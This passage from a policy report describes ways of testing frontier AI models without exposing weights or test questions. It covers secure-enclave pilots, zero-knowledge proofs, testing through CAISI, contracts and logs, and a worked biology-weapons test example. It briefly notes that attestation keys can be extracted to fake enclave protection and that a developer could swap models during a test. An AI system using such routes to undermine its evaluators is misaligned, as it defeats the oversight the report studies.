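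Anthropic and UK AISI tested an enclave in 2024 with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this purpose. In place of their secrets, they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public set of biology questions. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, note that Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code but not its questions, and that each side could veto any computation.

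The pilot was a rehearsal of the procedure, so its most useful result is how long the process took. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that writing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results accounted for 71 seconds of that, about 4%. People spent nearly all the rest reaching agreement, even though they had nothing real to lose. With an unreleased Claude and a classified test, the lawyers alone would need far longer. The institute could also see the full architecture of the pilot's model, GPT-2, which did not matter there but would matter a great deal for Claude.

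Google DeepMind ran a pilot with real secrets in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and two evaluators tested it separately:

- AVERI, an American non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them.
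- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. In an advance on the 2024 rehearsal, a foreign government's institute tested an American company's closed model without either side revealing its main secret.

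The pilot is weaker evidence of what Google would do with its best model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model that Google had put on sale in 2025, so a leak would have done the company little harm. The pilot shows that the procedure can work, but *Double Blind Evals* gives no scores, so the public learns nothing from it about the model's safety.

Trask and colleagues disclose that the protection for the evaluators also had gaps. The software contained proprietary Google functions that would have taken too much engineering to remove, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report.

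Google Cloud also supplied the computer. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chipmaker do not work together against them, which is reassuring when the provider is neutral. In this pilot, Google was both the provider and the developer from which the evaluators were hiding their questions, so Singapore's institute still had to trust it to some extent. A government with a more sensitive test should insist on a different host.

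### Model size, speed and attacks

The 2026 pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, which would take at least 13 such chips. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype that uses enclaves to verify benchmark results, noted that enclaves could not yet span several graphics chips.

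That limit is disappearing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer Nvidia systems that also encrypt the links between chips. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has run GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave on eight chips. In the test, an evaluator could also look at the model's internal activations with a tool made by UK AISI.

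McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the enclave made looking inside the model 33–38% slower, compared with about 5–7% for ordinary use. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave and so has an interest in the result, but they also published a breakdown. In one set of runs, a job took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool attached and 2.168 seconds with the tool inside an enclave. Most of the delay came from looking inside the model, which would slow an evaluator even without the enclave, so speed is a poor reason for a developer to refuse this arrangement.

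*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French government's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes that enclaves make attacks harder but cannot protect data from a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. ANSSI advises anyone facing that threat to use dedicated hardware instead of sharing a provider's machines. SecurityWeek reports that academic researchers with physical access to a server extracted the keys used for attestation, the check that software is running in a genuine enclave. With those keys, an attacker could run a model unprotected while appearing to use an enclave.

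The greatest danger comes from whoever physically hosts the server. If the developer hosts it, the evaluator's questions are at risk and the attestation might be false. If a foreign institute hosts it, the weights are at risk. A neutral host is better for both sides, but they would have to trust its guards.

The software around an enclave can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's audit of a system that Meta built to process private messages in enclaves. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Meta is a large company with skilled engineers and a strong incentive to make the system secure, so a small institute that builds its own should expect to make similar mistakes.

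Some tests are also hard to run inside a sealed enclave. Unlike a list of questions, a hacking test may need a simulated network and sometimes internet access. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could one day help contain dangerous models, because an enclave would halt if the model tampered with its own software. That would require checking the software continuously, but attestation usually covers only what the computer loaded when it started.

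### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. For a model test, the developer first publishes a commitment, which ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. The evaluator sends its questions, and the developer returns the answers with a proof that the committed weights produced them. The evaluator can check the proof but learns nothing else about the weights.

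This would stop a developer from secretly swapping in a safer model during the test. Neither side would have to trust a chipmaker, which makes it attractive for tests between rivals. If the developer later proved its public service used the same weights, customers would know the test applied to the model they were using.

However, the proof does not hide the evaluator's questions from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues found that two proposals for auditing models this way both assume the developer can see the whole audit. They would like a proof that a developer has not logged the questions, but in 2025 they knew of no work on one. A proof also cannot show that the test was good, or rule out that the developer has a more dangerous model it did not commit to.

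The other obstacle is the amount of computation. A zero-knowledge proof has to cover the arithmetic that produced the answer, and a model that uses 700 billion parameters for each token performs roughly 1.4 trillion operations per token. Charnock and colleagues think both zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves probably need to become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale. Enclaves have since run a model of about that size with modest delays, so they are the more practical choice for now.

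### Testing through a home-country institute

A foreign body could also leave the testing to an institute that the developer already trusts, so that it wouldn't need access to the model itself. For example, it could send its questions and marking scheme to CAISI, which would run them on an American developer's model under its existing agreement with that company. CAISI would then pass on whatever results the three parties had agreed to share.

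Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. They warn that developers would have to give up some control and that the intermediary would have to be unbiased. Developers would find it easier to give up that control to an institute in their home country, since American developers already give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards. But bias would be a bigger concern, because CAISI belongs to a government that wants the world to buy American AI, and an ally might wonder whether it would pass on a damaging result promptly.

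A score without details of the test would be of little use, even from an honest institute. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators state the test's purpose, their methods and data, the model's exact configuration and the sources of uncertainty. A foreign body could require these details in the agreement before handing over its questions. It could also check the institute's competence by having both of them test the same open-weight model and comparing the scores, though matching scores would not rule out dishonest reporting on the American model.

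The foreign body has to show its questions to another government, which may be a bigger concession than showing them to a company. Britain might accept this for many tests because it already shares intelligence with the United States. A UN body whose members include China and Russia would find it much harder to justify.

### Contracts, vetting and logs

All of these arrangements also need rules for the people involved. A contract can only restrict what evaluators do with information after they have seen it. Hurel and colleagues base their proposed controls on established security principles: give each person the least access the work requires, share no more data than necessary, end access on a fixed date, and assume that someone will eventually break in. They assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both, so that neither can leave it to the other.

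For a single test, the developer might vet three named testers, give each a separate key that works for 20 days, and cap how much they can spend. It would log their activity, then cancel the keys on the last day and check that they no longer work. The cap and the expiry date take little effort to set up, and METR's stolen key shows how much they can matter. UK AISI has also tightened its own procedures, and on 1 October 2026 it published an update on security changes to its frontier evaluations and the work that remained.

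Contracts protect a model least after the developer has handed over the weights. Hurel and colleagues report that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Contracts therefore work better as a supplement to remote access or enclaves than as a replacement for them.

The developer and the tester have conflicting interests in logging, because the records that would expose a dishonest tester also contain the test questions. One compromise would be to encrypt the logs and give the key to a third party, who would open them only if the developer had specific grounds for suspicion. The two sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as grounds.

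Other evaluators could ask for publication terms like Apollo's with OpenAI, which allow redaction of confidential details but not of unfavourable findings. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators are in a weak position to insist, because testing is voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part.

### An example: a secret biology test

Suppose an international body has written 200 difficult biology questions to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon. It wants to run them on an unreleased American model without safeguards. The developer is willing, and the US government has not objected. The questions must stay secret because they hint at what a weapon-maker would need to know and the body wants to use them again next year.

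| Who learns what | On the developer's premises | In an enclave | Through CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The international body | Every answer and the score, but not for certain which model gave them | The score, with proof of which software ran, and the answers if the developer agrees | Only the agreed results |
| The developer | Probably every question and answer | That a test took place, and the score if the body agrees | The questions, if the model runs on its servers; otherwise what CAISI tells it |
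| The US government | What the developer or the body tells it | What the developer or the body tells it | Every question and answer, and the score before the body gets it |

Two testers go to the developer's premises, load the questions onto a company computer and read the answers as they appear. They can follow up on a strange answer and ask an engineer about it. But they probably can't reuse the questions, because the evaluating body can't be sure that the next model won't have been trained on them. The testers may also remember some dangerous answers after they leave.

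An enclave lets the body keep its questions to itself. If the questions are multiple-choice, the software inside can mark the answers and release only the totals, so nobody sees a dangerous answer. If they require written answers, someone has to read those answers, as AVERI's staff did, or a second AI has to grade them inside the enclave. The body also has to decide beforehand which totals it needs.

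Suppose a model answers 130 of 200 questions correctly, or 65%, while human experts average 70%. If 40 of the 70 "wrong" answers were refusals, because the developer had not fully removed the safeguards, the model got 81% of the 160 questions it attempted right. It then looks considerably stronger than an expert, rather than slightly weaker as the 65% suggests. A body that had agreed to receive only the number of correct answers could not detect the refusals.

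CAISI would probably notice the refusals, since it can read the answers and ask the developer for a better version of the model. It can also consult government experts, and the developer doesn't have to vet a new outsider. The drawbacks are that the US government gets a full copy of an international body's weapons test, and the body has to trust what CAISI reports.

The body might do best to combine the last two arrangements. CAISI could host the enclave in its own facility, where the developer would be comfortable sending the weights, and the questions would stay encrypted. The body would still have to trust CAISI not to attack the hardware, but that is a smaller risk than giving CAISI the questions outright.

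### Which fears remain

An enclave protects best against theft of the weights, provided that nobody hostile controls the hardware. Testing on the developer's premises also keeps the weights in place, but visitors may see documents and pick up know-how. The risks of distillation and of misuse of a model without safeguards depend on how many answers leave the building, so an enclave prevents both if it releases only totals, but not if it releases full answers. An enclave that hides an evaluator's questions and returns every answer would let a dishonest evaluator work unobserved, which is worse for the developer than an ordinary API with logs.

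Beers and Toner conclude that developers can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. The conclusion was premature in 2025, when they described only one enclave test of an AI model between a developer and a government, and that test had used public stand-ins. After the Gemini pilot it is more persuasive, at least for lists of questions and smaller models. They acknowledge that the developer could approve or deny every computation in these pilots, and suggest legislation for cases where a developer refuses something important.

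None of these arrangements can remove a home government's veto. An enclave on American soil would help a company argue that it had exported nothing, since the weights stay in the country and the foreign evaluator receives only results. But the June directive cut off foreign users who had never received any weights, and in September the White House asked for time to secure American systems before British testers saw new models. Encryption would not meet the White House's wish for Americans to go first, but testing through CAISI would, because American officials would see the model and the results before anyone abroad. They could still stop a test by declining to run it.

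Running a test in an enclave also does not limit a regulator's power. If the EU's AI Office ran the biology test this way and found a breach, it could still act on the result, and cryptographic evidence of how the test ran would make the score harder for the developer to dispute. Sending the test through CAISI would only delay the AI Office, since it could formally request the results from the developer. A company that mainly fears a fine therefore has little reason to welcome better technology for testing its models.
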